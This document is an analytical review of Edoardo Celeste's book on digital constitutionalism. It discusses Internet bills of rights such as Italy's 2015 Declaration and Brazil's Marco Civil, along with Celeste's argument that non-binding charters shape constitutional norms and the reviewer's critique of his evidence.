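# Edoardo Celeste's "Digital Constitutionalism: The Role of Internet Bills of Rights" (2022)

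## The book and the declarations it studies

In *Digital Constitutionalism: The Role of Internet Bills of Rights*, Edoardo Celeste, a law scholar at Dublin City University, studies the many declarations in which campaign groups, academics, international bodies and occasionally parliaments have set out rights for people online. Routledge published the book in October 2022, but the imprint is dated 2023, so citations differ on the year. It is free to read under a Creative Commons licence. It has the same title as the doctoral thesis that Celeste (2023) cites in a later article.

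Most of these declarations come from people with no power to make law. Praxis, an Estonian think-tank, wrote one. A group of users on the discussion site Reddit drafted another in 2012, and in 2015 the American lawyer Mike Godwin published a "Great Charter" for Internet freedom in Cambodia. Yet the drafters use the language of a constitution, with preambles, numbered articles and sentences that begin "everyone has the right to". Celeste asks why they choose that language, why they bypass the usual constitutional channels, and how far their texts help to shape rights for the Internet age.

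### Constitutions, and what digital technology does to them

Celeste uses "constitution" broadly to mean the norms that organise a community, whether or not they appear in a document of that name. The older of their two functions is to balance power among those who hold it, as Magna Carta did between King John and his barons in 1215. From the seventeenth century, constitutional texts also protected individuals against the powerful. The French Declaration of 1789 combined the two functions in article 16, under which a society that fails to guarantee rights or to separate powers has no constitution.

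Celeste argues that both tasks have become harder because existing constitutions date from an "analogue" world. Digital tools allow states to watch whole populations, as the documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed. A few multinational companies also control the technology people use to speak, work and meet, but constitutional law developed mainly to restrain states. Legislators, courts, companies and civil society have all responded with norms of their own. Celeste uses the word "constitutionalisation" for this process, in which norms that protect rights and balance power emerge piecemeal, with no single framer.

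Celeste distinguishes the process from the ideas that guide it, which he calls digital constitutionalism. Constitutionalism is a set of values: democracy, the rule of law, the separation of powers and human rights. Digital constitutionalism is the strand of constitutional thought aimed at carrying those values into the digital society. In his 2019 article *Digital constitutionalism*, he called it an "ideology", in the non-pejorative sense of a structured set of ideals.

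Other scholars use "digital constitutionalism" differently. Nicolas Suzor uses it for a project to limit the power of technology companies, partly through ordinary statutes informed by constitutional values. Vagias Karavas uses it for online communities that write their own constitutional rules, with the state kept to a minimum. Dennis Redeker, Lex Gill and Urs Gasser apply it to the declarations themselves. Celeste treats all these meanings as parts of one idea. That seems generous, since Karavas and Suzor want quite different things from the state, though both are concerned with limiting dominant power.

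Celeste uses the term "Internet bill of rights" for a declaration, usually non-binding, that sets out rights and principles for the digital society in constitutional language. The drafters call their texts charters, declarations, manifestos or Magna Cartas.

### Where the idea of a written charter came from

The first people to use constitutional language for the Internet wanted to keep governments out. In 1994 Esther Dyson and three co-authors published a "Magna Carta for the Knowledge Age", and in 1996 John Perry Barlow followed with a "Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace", in which he told nation-states that they had no business in a world without bodies. As Celeste reconstructs it, they assumed that pure speech could do no physical harm and that the network would develop its own rules. Critics replied that government and commerce would fill the space instead. Celeste thinks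 mass surveillance and the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook users' data proved them right.

Stefano Rodotà, an Italian legal scholar who had headed his country's data protection authority, used the old form for a nearly opposite purpose. In October 2005 he called for a charter of rights for the Internet in the newspaper *La Repubblica*, and the next month he brought the appeal to the United Nations' World Summit on the Information Society in Tunis. He answered the objection that a charter would restrict a free medium by arguing that states and companies were already restricting people's rights online, and that declarations have historically been the basis for expanding rights. He chose the phrase "bill of rights" for its symbolic force. He saw a written right as a tool in the fight to secure that right in practice, which writing it down would not do by itself.

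Rodotà's charter was to be traditional only in form. He rejected the ways earlier constitutions had been made, by grant from an enlightened prince or by vote of a constituent assembly, and he had no faith in a treaty drafted by diplomats. States, companies and above all citizens would have to write the charter together. It would also have to be global, because he thought national sovereignty could no longer keep rights secure. Judges would then work out what its general principles required.

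The other constitutional schemes that Celeste compares with this one are less literal:

- Lawrence Lessig, an American legal scholar, argued that software already regulates what users can do ("code is law"). He wanted legislators and judges to see that the values of the US Constitution were built into it.
- Gunther Teubner, a German legal theorist, expected many "civil constitutions" to grow up outside the state, as campaigners, trade unions and consumer groups push back against the rules that powerful companies make for themselves.
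- Ingolf Pernice, also German, kept the state as a foundation. He saw the basic legal order of Internet governance as one partial constitution among several in a global framework, and doubted that a treaty would ever contain it.

None of the three depends on a single founding document. Rodotà relies on one, so his followers had to ask who should write it. Giovanna De Minico proposed a supranational public authority that would gather comments from everyone concerned and then decide. She feared that corporate interests would capture a text that the Internet community wrote for itself. Kinfe Micheal Yilma preferred a declaration by the UN General Assembly.

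Gaetano Azzariti agreed that rights online need a global response, but he doubted that it should be a single text. He saw one document addressed to the whole of humankind as "constitutional colonialism". He favoured a slower route, in which many authors, including civil society, produce many charters that work through persuasion, influence and dialogue. He thought digital rights could be defined democratically only in this way. Celeste points out that this brings Azzariti, a critic of Teubner, rather close to Teubner's plural constitutions. Such charters were already appearing, and Celeste suspects that Azzariti took the idea from them. In 2014, one coalition issued an African Declaration on Internet Rights and Freedoms and another issued a Delhi Declaration for a Just and Equitable Internet. A German working group proposed a charter for the European Union in 2016.

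Rodotà's appeal in Tunis contributed to this increase. The Italian government endorsed it, and a discussion group formed around it at the Internet Governance Forum, the yearly meeting that grew out of the summit. After a merger in 2009, the group became the Internet Rights and Principles Coalition, which released the first draft of a Charter of Human Rights and Principles for the Internet in 2010 and condensed it into ten principles the next year.

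### Italy's declaration and Brazil's statute

Nearly a decade after Tunis, Rodotà had the chance to write a charter himself. In July 2014 Laura Boldrini, President of the Italian Chamber of Deputies, set up a committee on Internet rights and duties, chaired by Rodotà. Its members were one member of parliament from each group and several outside experts, according to the Nexa Center, a research centre in Turin whose co-director was among them. A committee member's message of March 2015, *Italy's draft Declaration of Internet Rights*, says the committee was asked to survey existing charters, beginning with the one from the Internet Rights and Principles Coalition, and to produce a draft before Italy's presidency of the European Union ended in December 2014. The draft was meant to prompt the Italian government to act, but the member wrote that it had not yet done so.

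The committee published its draft in October 2014 and took comments online until the end of March 2015. According to the motion that later went before the Chamber, printed in the Camera dei Deputati's *Testi allegati all'ordine del giorno* (2015), the committee met twelve times, spent six of those sittings on hearings and heard 46 people and bodies, while the consultation platform drew 14,099 visits and 587 opinions. That was a small response for a country of some sixty million, but a good deal more than most legal drafts attract. The committee adopted the final text on 28 July 2015.

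It has a preamble and 14 articles. Some restate familiar rights for a new setting. For example, a person's devices and electronic communications are inviolable unless the law provides an exception and a judge authorises it with reasons. Others go further, such as by making internet access a fundamental right that includes the freedom to choose one's device, operating system and applications. Consent cannot justify processing personal data where there is a significant imbalance of power between the person and whoever processes the data. No decision that significantly affects people may rest solely on automated profiling. Platforms that provide essential services must, under certain conditions, make their main technologies and data work with those of other platforms.

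In one chapter, Celeste dates the Chamber's endorsement to July 2015, but that was when the committee voted. The motion was on the Chamber's agenda for 3 November 2015, and the deputies approved it unanimously, as the Italian legal site Note Legali reported. It committed the government to promoting the Declaration's principles at home, in Europe and internationally, but did not make the Declaration law. Rodotà said the Declaration's value was cultural and political, according to the publishers' association WAN-IFRA.

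Within days of the committee's vote, the Italian constitutional lawyers Pollicino and Bassini (2015) wrote in *An Internet Bill of Rights?* that the outcome was "an exclusively political document", so a statute that contradicted it would remain valid. They also doubted that it would suit other legal systems. For example, its right to have search engines remove links to outdated information would be hard to reconcile with the First Amendment in the United States. They also criticized the lack of a clear reference to freedom of expression. The final text has one sentence against limits on free expression, in the article on network security, but no separate article on the right. The point about the First Amendment lends some support to Azzariti, since even a text that presents itself as universal reflects the legal culture of its drafters.

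Brazil followed a similar process but reached a different outcome. In 2007 the law professor Ronaldo Lemos argued that the country needed a civil-rights framework for the Internet to complement a pending bill on cybercrime. The Internet Society (2015), a non-profit organisation that works on Internet policy, dates the start to 2009, when the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee issued a set of principles. The federal government then ran a two-phase online consultation together with a research centre at the Getulio Vargas Foundation. The consultation took place in 2009 and 2010 and drew about 2,000 comments, according to GISWatch, a series of civil-society reports. *Notes on the creation and impacts of Brazil's Internet Bill of Rights* (2017) describes the result as the product of the national government's first large-scale attempt to use the Internet in law-making.

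President Dilma Rousseff gave the Marco Civil da Internet bill urgent status in Congress, and debate intensified once Snowden's documents showed that American surveillance had included her. The bill became Law 12,965 on 23 April 2014. Like any Brazilian statute, it binds courts, companies and the state. When Celeste wrote, no other country had passed a comprehensive act of this kind. Nigeria came close, but in 2019 its president refused to sign a digital rights bill that both houses had approved.

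Celeste counts the Marco Civil as an Internet bill of rights even though it is a binding law, the only one among the texts he examines most closely. His category therefore depends on a text's content, tone and origins, with the Italian Declaration as the model. The Brazilian statute fits awkwardly with his later argument that the strength of these declarations lies in their lack of legal force.

### What earlier studies had done

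Lawyers had mostly written about single documents, especially the Italian and Brazilian ones. The few comparative studies came from several disciplines, and Celeste reviews each one.

Francesca Musiani, Elena Pavan and Claudia Padovani published the earliest study in 2009. They analysed the vocabulary of ten texts from 1996 to 2006 that were presented as charters or bills of rights for the Internet, grouping them by whether they came before, during or after the World Summit. They found some common themes but no consistent view of human rights in the digital age, and little use of the human rights law that states had built up over sixty years. The scholars expected a variety of non-binding instruments to follow, rather than a formal constitution.

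Two larger studies appeared in 2015. Rolf H. Weber examined 52 documents for UNESCO, for the narrower purpose of checking them against the agency's concept of "Internet Universality", which combines rights, openness, accessibility and participation by all interested parties. No document covered all four elements. Gill, Redeker and Gasser, at Harvard's Berkman Center, analysed 30 texts from 1999 to 2015 through close reading and word counts. They found that the focus had shifted over time from public institutions to private companies, and from the world to a region or a country. The issues had also become more specific and the instruments more formal, and the Snowden revelations had influenced the content. These trends are tentative, because the sample was small and the researchers chose the texts themselves.

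In 2017, Yilma drew on the Berkman work to ask whether such declarations helped protect privacy, and was sceptical. He saw a risk of "rights inflation" when the real problem was enforcing existing rights. He also thought that so many uncoordinated efforts weakened one another, which is the obvious reply to Azzariti. He noted that most of the proposals came from Western countries.

Celeste claims to fill two gaps in earlier research. First, nobody had systematically analysed all the texts that the literature mentions. Each study had used its own definition and selection, so the same document rarely appeared in more than one. Second, only Yilma had combined a systematic reading of the texts with a theory of their constitutional role, and only for privacy. The second claim is more substantial, because Gill, Redeker and Gasser had already shown what a careful comparison could find but had left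 open whether a declaration that no court will enforce has any place in constitutional law. On the first, Celeste's advantage is mainly scale. The book's collection has almost 200 texts, while the longest earlier list, an online database of media policy documents, had 59.

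## The argument that non-binding declarations do constitutional work

To the question that the Berkman researchers left open, Celeste answers that even unenforceable declarations have a place in constitutional law. His argument takes up six of the book's chapters and has five steps:

1. Digital technology disturbs the constitutional balance of powers and rights in four ways. It strengthens states, strengthens technology companies, makes rights such as free expression easier to exercise, and makes violations of rights more likely.
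2. The norms that emerge in response are what Celeste calls "constitutional counteractions". A norm counts as one if its purpose is to protect rights or balance power, whatever its formal rank.
3. No single counteraction can deal with the whole disturbance, because power now lies with many actors in many places. The counteractions complement one another and form one plural process of constitutionalisation, in which none ranks above the rest.
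4. The process adapts the existing values of constitutionalism to new conditions and does not replace them.
5. Declarations are part of the process. Since they bind nobody, their drafters have the most freedom to experiment, and their ideas can then pass to institutions with the power to act on them.

Easier free expression counts as a disturbance because an improvement also creates gaps. Once people look for work and deal with the government online, anyone without internet access loses out, and a constitution written earlier does not settle whether the state owes them access.

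The move from the first step to the second is less well supported. Celeste describes the constitutional order as "homeostatic", like a body that regulates its own temperature, and compares its reactions to Newton's third law of motion. But he also writes that a counteraction "is – or better, has to be –" what follows a social change, which shifts from a prediction to a demand. His examples of new norms support the prediction that somebody will respond, but they do not establish that the responses restore a balance.

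### Counteractions from constitutions to domain names

Celeste pairs each disturbance with a counteraction. Laws requiring public bodies to publish documents electronically let citizens watch the state in return. Rules of due process for online platforms limit the power of companies. A right to Internet access responds to people's growing dependence on it, and data protection responds to the new risks.

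These norms are at very different stages of development. European countries began to legislate on data protection in the 1970s, the Council of Europe produced a convention on it in 1981, and the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights listed data protection separately from privacy in 2000. Due process on platforms is much less settled. Celeste attributes the difference to the age of the problem and the amount of related law that already exists, an idea he takes from Rodotà's remark that Italian law on the Internet was "fuller" than Brazil's.

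The sources of the norms vary just as much. Greece added a right to take part in the "Information Society" to its constitution in 2001. In 2009 the French Constitutional Council found a freedom to go online in article 11 of the 1789 Declaration, which protects the free communication of ideas. Private arbitrators have also made such norms. Jack Myers, a former employee of the tyre company Bridgestone Firestone, registered the company's name as a domain name and used the site to complain about his pension. The company brought a claim under the rules of ICANN, the non-profit corporation that manages Internet domain names, and the arbitrators rejected it in 2000. They held that free speech gave Myers a legitimate interest in the name, although the policy they applied did not mention free speech.

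A category this wide includes some doubtful cases. Until May 2018 Facebook called its terms of service a "Statement of Rights and Responsibilities", and Celeste finds most of his counteractions in the principles from which the company said it had derived those terms. He also reports a more cynical reading, in which the constitutional tone was a façade that distracted users from unfair terms, or what Kendra Albert called a "legal talisman". A definition based on a norm's purpose cannot easily separate a rule that restrains a company from one that only appears to. Celeste also concedes that he found it hard to give examples from platforms' own decisions about users' posts, because the companies did not publish reasoned judgments.

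### How a principle moves from the state to a platform

Celeste's fourth step relies on a two-part operation that he credits to a 2004 essay by Teubner. "Generalisation" takes a constitutional principle out of its original setting and reduces it to its general form. "Re-specification" restates that form for the new setting. Celeste thinks lawyers cannot simply transplant a principle, because its usual wording assumes a state with a territory, officials and courts. Both terms appear in the subtitle of his later article, *Internet Bills of Rights* (2023).

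Due process illustrates the argument. Suppose a social media company removes a user's post. If a government official had removed it, the user could demand to know which existing rule the post broke and challenge the decision before an independent court. Against the company, the user can rely mainly on a contract that the company wrote. International human rights law formally binds states, not companies. It requires states to make sure that companies respect people's rights, which gives the user a much less direct way to get the post restored.

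Generalised beyond officials and courts, the principle is roughly that anyone with power over another person's rights should follow rules fixed in advance, and that the person affected should be able to contest the decision before somebody else. David Kaye, then the United Nations Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression, adapted this principle to platforms in a 2018 report. He wanted companies to define their content rules beforehand, avoid arbitrary choices and let users appeal, and he proposed an independent "social media council". Celeste sees the rule of law, the right to appeal and the separation of powers in these proposals.

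The Santa Clara Principles, a declaration by a group of NGOs and academics, did something similar in the same year, asking companies for a "meaningful opportunity for timely appeal of any content removal or account suspention".

Some parts of due process are easier to apply to companies than others. A company can set up an appeal fairly easily, but it still writes the rules, applies them and judges the result. Only something like Kaye's council would give the user an independent judge, and Celeste admits that his proposals are partly undeveloped and far from generally accepted.

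Celeste also cites a 2017 German statute on social networks as imposing minimal due process rights. But the procedure he quotes is for complaints about unlawful content. It most obviously helps someone who wants a post taken down, while the user in the example needs a way to get one restored.

Extending such duties to companies is a large change, and Suzor has called for "a new constitutionalism" to deal with them. Celeste instead sees an evolution, in which drafters apply old values to a new target, private power. This is plausible for due process, where the general principle stays recognisable throughout. It is less helpful for weighing a user's rights against a company's own rights and commercial freedoms, which a government department does not have.

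### Why the lack of legal force might help

Gill, Redeker and Gasser described the declarations as part of a "proto-constitutional discourse". Celeste adopts the term and builds his main thesis on it. A proto-constitutional text has no constitutional force, but its authors put social demands into constitutional language and so pass them on to bodies that can act on them.

Celeste acknowledges that Internet bills of rights carry little legal weight, and thinks they have hardly any legal influence even in practice. They lack the standing that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights had even before the Treaty of Lisbon made it legally binding. They also have not become customary international law, as some scholars believe the Universal Declaration of Human Rights has.

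Most lawyers who saw any potential in the declarations therefore hoped that a state or the United Nations would eventually adopt one. Luca Belli, for example, proposed adding the Italian Declaration to Italy's constitution as a separate instrument, as France had done with its Environmental Charter in 2005. Celeste argues that this view overlooks what the declarations can do now, and that their "force" comes from being non-binding. He gives three reasons, which he calls experimentalism, communicability and gradualism.

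Celeste uses "experimentalism" to mean that drafters can propose a right on which no consensus exists, since no parliament has to pass it and no judge has to apply it. Campaign groups, companies and individuals can also draft together without following legislative procedure. This freedom helps produce ideas, but the word "experiment" fits only loosely, because nobody tries the proposals out. Drafters therefore usually can't learn that a rule works badly, as a legislature can.

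Celeste argues that declarations use the constitutional style because it communicates well. Companies make many of the rules of online life in long policies or in software, where few people notice them. Almost anyone recognises a sentence that begins "everyone has the right to", and readers can compare it with other declarations or with their own constitution. The style also gives drafters concepts that lawyers have developed over centuries for limiting power. It makes a text easy to understand as a claim about rights, but, as Facebook's old terms illustrate, readers can't infer from the style whether anyone will honour the claim.

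Celeste uses gradualism to explain why having so many declarations is useful. In 1997 the US Supreme Court observed that anyone with a phone line could become a town crier. Celeste adds that that person can now also become a constitutional author, and he welcomes this. Teubner had written that civil constitutions grow slowly, without the "big bang" of a constituent assembly. Celeste places the declarations halfway between civil and political constitutions. Their drafters openly use the language of a founding document, but they work outside official institutions and add to the discussion a little at a time. He quotes Cicero, who reported Cato's view that Rome had a better constitution than other states because many men had made it over several centuries.

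This works only if drafters learn from one another. The Italian committee had instructions to do so, but the inconsistency that Musiani, Pavan and Padovani found is less encouraging.

Celeste also argues that a larger number of texts means more involvement by civil society and "ultimately, greater democracy". Earlier in the book he writes that the declarations are not "the product of democratic deliberation". Both statements can be true if democracy means only that more people take part. But most drafters select themselves, and the people they claim rights for cannot vote them out. Yilma raised the question of legitimacy in a 2021 article, which Celeste mentions only in a footnote.

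### Compensation and stimulation

Because of these features, Celeste gives the declarations two roles. They compensate for the caution and slowness of official institutions, and they stimulate those institutions by supplying ideas that politicians, judges or companies may adopt once enough people agree. He adapts the idea of compensation from the international lawyer Anne Peters, who argued that globalisation had weakened national constitutions and that international constitutional norms should make up for the loss. Celeste pictures the different kinds of norm as connected vessels, with ideas flowing between them.

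Compensation is easy to accept if it means only that declarations include rights that laws leave out, but a right of appeal that exists only in a declaration does not help a user whose post has disappeared. The argument therefore depends mostly on stimulation, which is a causal claim. In the chapter where he makes it, Celeste does not trace any idea from an Internet bill of rights into a statute, a judgment or a company's rules.

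Brazil is probably the best candidate, since the Steering Committee's principles preceded the Marco Civil. But the government's consultation and the Snowden documents also played a part, so the principles were at most one cause among several.

### What a new right reveals about the old constitution

Celeste also thinks the declarations can help diagnose problems in a constitutional system, even if they influence no one. He calls them a "litmus test" of the system's health. If drafters propose a new right or adapt an old one, he takes this as a sign of "constitutional anaemia", a serious mismatch between constitutional norms and social reality.

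Chemists know what turns litmus paper red, but a group may write a right into a charter for many reasons, such as to attract attention, to advance a business interest, because an earlier charter had it, or because its members dislike a rule that works as intended. New rights are evidence of what their authors want, but concluding that the constitution lacks something requires a further step.

Celeste's own account of constitutional change makes that step harder. An old norm may cover a new situation as it stands, cover it only if judges interpret the norm more broadly, or fail to cover it even then. Only the last case leaves what he calls a constitutional "vacuum", but drafters might propose a new right in any of the three.

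Internet access and platform appeals illustrate the difference. The Italian Declaration makes access a fundamental right, but the French Constitutional Council had already derived a freedom of access from a text of 1789. In France, at least, the old norm could still be applied to the internet. The demand for appeals against platforms is better evidence of anaemia. In the United States, for example, the "state action doctrine" limits constitutional guarantees to the conduct of public bodies, so a judge has little basis for applying them when a private company removes a post.

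To tell a gap from a preference, one would first check whether the same right appears in texts from different parts of the world and by authors with different interests. A right that companies, campaigners and governments all propose is harder to explain as a preference. But if ten drafters copied an article from one earlier charter, their agreement is closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

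Court judgments and complaints to regulators would be more direct evidence than the declarations. They could show whether people suffered the harm in question and failed to get a remedy because no norm covered it. It would also help to look for errors in the test, such as rights in declarations that existing law already secures well and known gaps that no declaration mentions. Without such evidence, nobody can say how reliable the test is. The book's collection of texts can help answer the question about recurrence, but not the others.

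### Rights inflation and the law of the horse

The same uncertainty lies behind Yilma's charge of "rights inflation", since he saw no evidence that existing human rights law was failing to cover digital life. If enforcement is the real problem, drafters who propose new rights have misunderstood it, and they may devalue the rights people already have.

Celeste replies that it makes no sense to speak of "rights inflation", because the declarations only compensate for and stimulate other constitutional instruments, and are not meant to stand beside or replace them. This answers the charge while the declarations remain non-binding. But if the stimulation works, legislators will turn the proposed rights into law, and the list of rights will grow as Yilma feared. The reply also does not address the point about enforcement. A better answer would start from the platforms, because existing rights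 apply to these companies only indirectly and stricter enforcement might not be enough.

Celeste answers Yilma's complaint that the texts are uncoordinated by arguing that the process is gradual and that the variety is a way of testing solutions. This reply fits the early years of drafting better than the later ones. Testing should eventually lead people to drop the versions that fail, and Celeste says little about how this would happen.

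The second objection comes from an argument about what law schools should teach. In 1996 Frank Easterbrook, an American federal judge who also taught at the University of Chicago, compared courses on the law of cyberspace to a course on "the law of the horse". He said that many cases involve people who buy horses or get kicked by them, but that students will understand those cases better if they study the general rules on sales and injuries. He also doubted that lawmakers could fit rules to a technology that changed so quickly, and argued that if they did not know what was best, they should let people make their own arrangements.

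Celeste adapts Easterbrook's argument to declarations of rights, which Easterbrook was not writing about. In this version, a charter for the Internet is a "constitution of the horse". Celeste makes the adaptation because other critics, including Carlo Blengino, had raised a similar objection, that a charter designed for one technology could soon be out of date.

Celeste takes part of his reply from Lessig's 1999 answer to Easterbrook. Lessig argued that people can learn a general lesson from cyberspace, because it shows how far social norms, markets and software design regulate behaviour alongside law. Celeste thinks that the declarations likewise draw attention to the many places where constitutional norms now arise. He adds that the Internet is hardly a niche, and cites Rodotà's description of it as the largest public space humanity has known.

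Celeste also rejects the idea that lawyers should settle older problems first. Easterbrook had pointed out that the law had not yet adapted even to photocopiers. Celeste answers that people now copy documents with a phone and send them by email, so the old problem is no longer separate from the new one.

The importance of the Internet is a good answer to the comparison with horses, but the photocopier example also helps the critics. If digital and analogue life have merged, it is less clear why anyone should write a charter for the digital part alone. Blengino makes this point in a title that calls for the Internet within rights instead of rights within the Internet. Celeste responds that the narrow focus is useful as an alarm, because it marks the area of constitutional law that needs attention. That response depends on the litmus test, so it holds only if we can tell a gap in the law from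 a drafter's wish.

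## What the analysis of the declarations found

To learn which rights drafters ask for, Celeste first listed every document that earlier scholars had mentioned. There were 172, dated between 1986 and 2016. He then searched the web for phrases such as "internet bill of rights" and "digital magna carta", which brought the total to 199. A document only had to set out rights or principles for the digital society to enter this wide set. It therefore includes manifestos and declarations, but also guidelines, bills, statutes and the green papers with which the European Commission opens a policy discussion.

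Celeste picked a narrow set of 26 texts from the wide set, using the Italian Declaration as his model. He wanted comprehensive charters in the language of constitutional law, preferably ones that many different parties had discussed. The oldest two are from 1997, and 21 of the 26 date from 2010 or later. By a rough count from the book's appendix, 15 come from civil-society groups, online communities or private individuals, and eight come from legislators, governments or intergovernmental bodies. The other three, including the principles of the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee, are harder to classify.

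Most of the book's analysis concerns the narrow set of 26 texts, which Celeste chose because they sound like constitutions. The analysis therefore cannot show that declarations of digital rights typically sound that way. The 26 make up about 13 per cent of the wide set, and finding out whether they are typical would require comparing them with the other 173 texts.

Celeste coded the declarations, which means he marked passages in the texts and gave each one a label. He refers readers to a manual by Johnny Saldaña for the procedure. He does not report how he chose the passages, what instructions he followed in labelling them, or whether a second person coded the same texts, which is the usual check on whether the labels depend on the reader. These omissions matter little when he reports which word a drafter used for the subject of a charter, because anyone can look it up, but they matter more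 when he judges whether a clause "translates" an old right or creates a new one. He gives no totals for the rights themselves, only words such as "many" and "some", with footnotes that name examples.

### What the texts are about

The only full counts in the book concern subject matter, meaning the thing to which a charter is supposed to apply. These are the most common terms, with the much rarer references to artificial intelligence for comparison:

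| Term for the subject | Narrow set (26 texts) | Wide set (199 texts) |
|---|---|---|
| Internet | 23 | 153 |
| Information and communication | 6 | 47 |
| Digital | 6 | 42 |
| Online | 5 | 20 |
| Cyber | 3 | 19 |
| Artificial intelligence or machine learning | 0 | 6 |

The columns add up to more than the number of texts because one text can carry several labels. A single row can also count a text twice. Celeste names four charters in the narrow set that never use "Internet" for their subject, which leaves 22 texts rather than the 23 in the row. The row probably adds 22 texts labelled "Internet" to one labelled "Internet-related technologies". Similarly, the six mentions of artificial intelligence or machine learning come from five texts. These differences are small and do not change the ranking, but the rows are best read as counts of labels.

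Only 8 of the 26 texts and 33 of the 199 define their subject, and the definitions differ. Many drafters call the Internet a "network of networks", others an infrastructure or a "multi-media platform", and in 1997 the European Parliament added that it was indestructible. In a 2013 bill for a Magna Carta for Philippine Internet Freedom, the legislator Miriam Defensor Santiago proposed to borrow definitions, where possible, from technical bodies such as ICANN and the World Wide Web Consortium. ICANN's glossary had no definition to borrow, the Consortium relied on Wikipedia's, and the bill ended up with its own.

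The declarations' vocabulary is unsettled. Drafters referred to the "electronic" world mainly in the 1990s and to social media or artificial intelligence only in recent years, while "Internet" and "information society" recur throughout. Celeste thinks the drafters are looking for terms that will outlast current technology. He cites the jurist Piero Calamandrei, who told Italy's constituent assembly in 1947 that a constitution should be "presbyopic", or long-sighted.

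Loose drafting is a simpler explanation. Celeste observes that drafters seem to use "Internet", "cyberspace" and "information society" as synonyms, sometimes within one text. A drafter searching for the right word would probably choose one and define it, and most of these drafters did neither. The change over time also has an ordinary explanation, since people who weren't writing charters stopped talking about the "electronic" world too. Records of drafters arguing over a term would support Celeste's reading, but he doesn't cite any.

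Celeste's practical advice is valid under either interpretation. He suggests that drafters describe what the Internet does for people, such as letting them communicate and deliberate, and say less about its technical features, which will change.

### Whom the texts bind and protect

Most of the 26 charters have no territorial limit. Even the drafters of national texts tend to acknowledge that the internet is global, as Brazil's legislators did in the Marco Civil. Celeste compares the charters in this respect to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

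He also finds that drafters give duties to companies as well as states. In a 2011 declaration, the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers wrote that "public and private actors" should uphold human rights in their operations and in the design of new technologies. In 2012, the writers' association PEN International went further and said technology companies should change or withdraw their plans for a country if human rights violations were likely to follow.

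Gill, Redeker and Gasser had already seen the declarations' focus move towards companies in *Towards Digital Constitutionalism?* (2015). Celeste goes on to argue that, because constitutional rights mainly bind states, drafters who address companies directly are pointing to a gap in constitutional protection.

Celeste says that the majority of the charters impose direct obligations on private actors, but he gives no count. One of the most developed, the Charter of Human Rights and Principles for the Internet, fits this claim poorly. It calls on "every organ of society" to promote its rights, but its explanatory text says that "in practice most of its provisions will only be binding on the State", and it offers companies guidelines.

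Some drafters also protect companies. Under the Brazilian Steering Committee's principles, action against illegal activity should target the people responsible and spare the "means of access and transport". Celeste reconciles the two positions by distinguishing firms that only carry traffic, which are exempt, from those that run social networks, which have more responsibility for what happens there. The African Declaration on Internet Rights and Freedoms, for example, calls for intermediaries that make their own decisions about content to allow appeals.

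Celeste finds that drafters grant rights to "everyone" or "all persons", not only to the citizens of a state. UNESCO's Code of Ethics for the Information Society covers every person "irrespective of where they live". When drafters do write "citizen", he thinks they often give the word a new meaning. For example, Robert Gelman wrote in 1997 on behalf of the "citizens of cyberspace".

Some of Celeste's own examples are exceptions. The European Commission wrote its Code of EU Online Rights to tell citizens about protections they already had under EU law. Godwin's charter for Cambodia refers to "the Citizens' Internet rights and freedoms", and the Reddit draft opens in the name of "the People of the Free World". The general pattern may well hold, but the 26 texts are less uniform than Celeste's account of a new global "social contract" implies.

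### How people drafted them

Celeste sees openness as the common feature of how the declarations were drafted. His clearest examples are two charters that Internet users wrote together. In 2012 a Reddit group called Free Internet Activism drafted a Digital Bill of Rights on the site. The next year the news website Mashable invited its readers to write another in a shared Google document. Mashable is a company, so Celeste counts this as a civil-society text only in a broad sense.

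The charter from the Internet Governance Forum took longer to develop. The Internet Rights and Principles Coalition released a first draft in 2010 and a second, for public comment, a few months later. By 2019 the charter was in its seventh edition. It is a good example of the evolving texts Celeste has in mind, though hard to date. His appendix lists it under 2010 but links to the fifth edition, so some of its clauses may be later than 2010.

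Other groups used conferences, wikis or online consultations. Intergovernmental bodies adopted the UNESCO code and the Council of Europe's declaration, but Celeste notes that UNESCO reported consulting extensively beforehand and that the Council presented its text as building on the work of others.

Celeste concludes that almost all the charters have a participatory element. This is true only in a weak sense, because for charters by a single author he counts publishing a proposal and inviting discussion, as Gelman did. Much of his evidence is also the drafters' own descriptions of the process, and people who want support for a charter have a reason to call it inclusive. Judging how open the drafting was would require knowing how many people took part, who they were and whether their comments changed the text.

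### Rights that drafters restated

Celeste sorts the contents of the charters by how much the drafters changed existing rights. They repeated some rights for the online world, adapted others, and developed others into new ones. He says that translating rights for the online world is a matter of degree, so the boundaries between these categories are partly his own.

The declarations start from existing human rights law. Drafters cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights most often, and Celeste's footnote names nine of the 26 charters that refer to it. Musiani, Pavan and Padovani had found little use of human rights law in texts up to 2006, but seven of the nine charters Celeste names date from 2010 or later. Drafters may have started using human rights law more, although the two studies chose their texts differently.

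Freedom of expression needed the least adaptation for the Internet. The participants in NETmundial, a 2014 meeting on Internet governance in Brazil, copied article 19 of the Universal Declaration word for word. That article, written in 1948, protects expression "through any media and regardless of frontiers", so it covers smartphones as well as newspapers. Other drafters only spelled out what the old wording now includes. In the African Declaration, for example, the mandatory blocking of a whole website is "analogous to banning a newspaper or broadcaster".

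Drafters extended the rights to free association and private correspondence to online activity. The Council of Europe's 2016 recommendation says that people may use social media to form associations, including trade unions, and to organise peaceful assemblies. UNESCO's code adds a right to assemble in virtual space itself. The Mashable charter gives emails and instant messages "the same legal protections as a user's traditional letters".

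Celeste argues that repeating an existing right is useful because people may not realise it applies. The Commission likewise justified its code by saying that the rules were scattered across many laws and consumers might not know them. This is a sensible purpose, but it is closer to public information than to constitutional reform. The code also weakens the claim that each charter reveals a fault in the law, because its drafters thought the law was adequate and only wanted people to know it.

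### Rights that drafters adapted

Celeste thinks three other rights need to be generalised and re-specified before they make sense online: due process, non-discrimination and privacy. Drafters extend due process to decisions by platforms.

Celeste derives net neutrality from non-discrimination. Net neutrality is the principle that network operators should treat all traffic alike. The Marco Civil requires operators to handle data packets equally ("on an isonomic basis"), whatever their content, origin or destination, with exceptions for technical necessity and emergency services. He also derives "multilingualism" from non-discrimination, the principle that people who speak minority languages or have disabilities should be able to use what is online.

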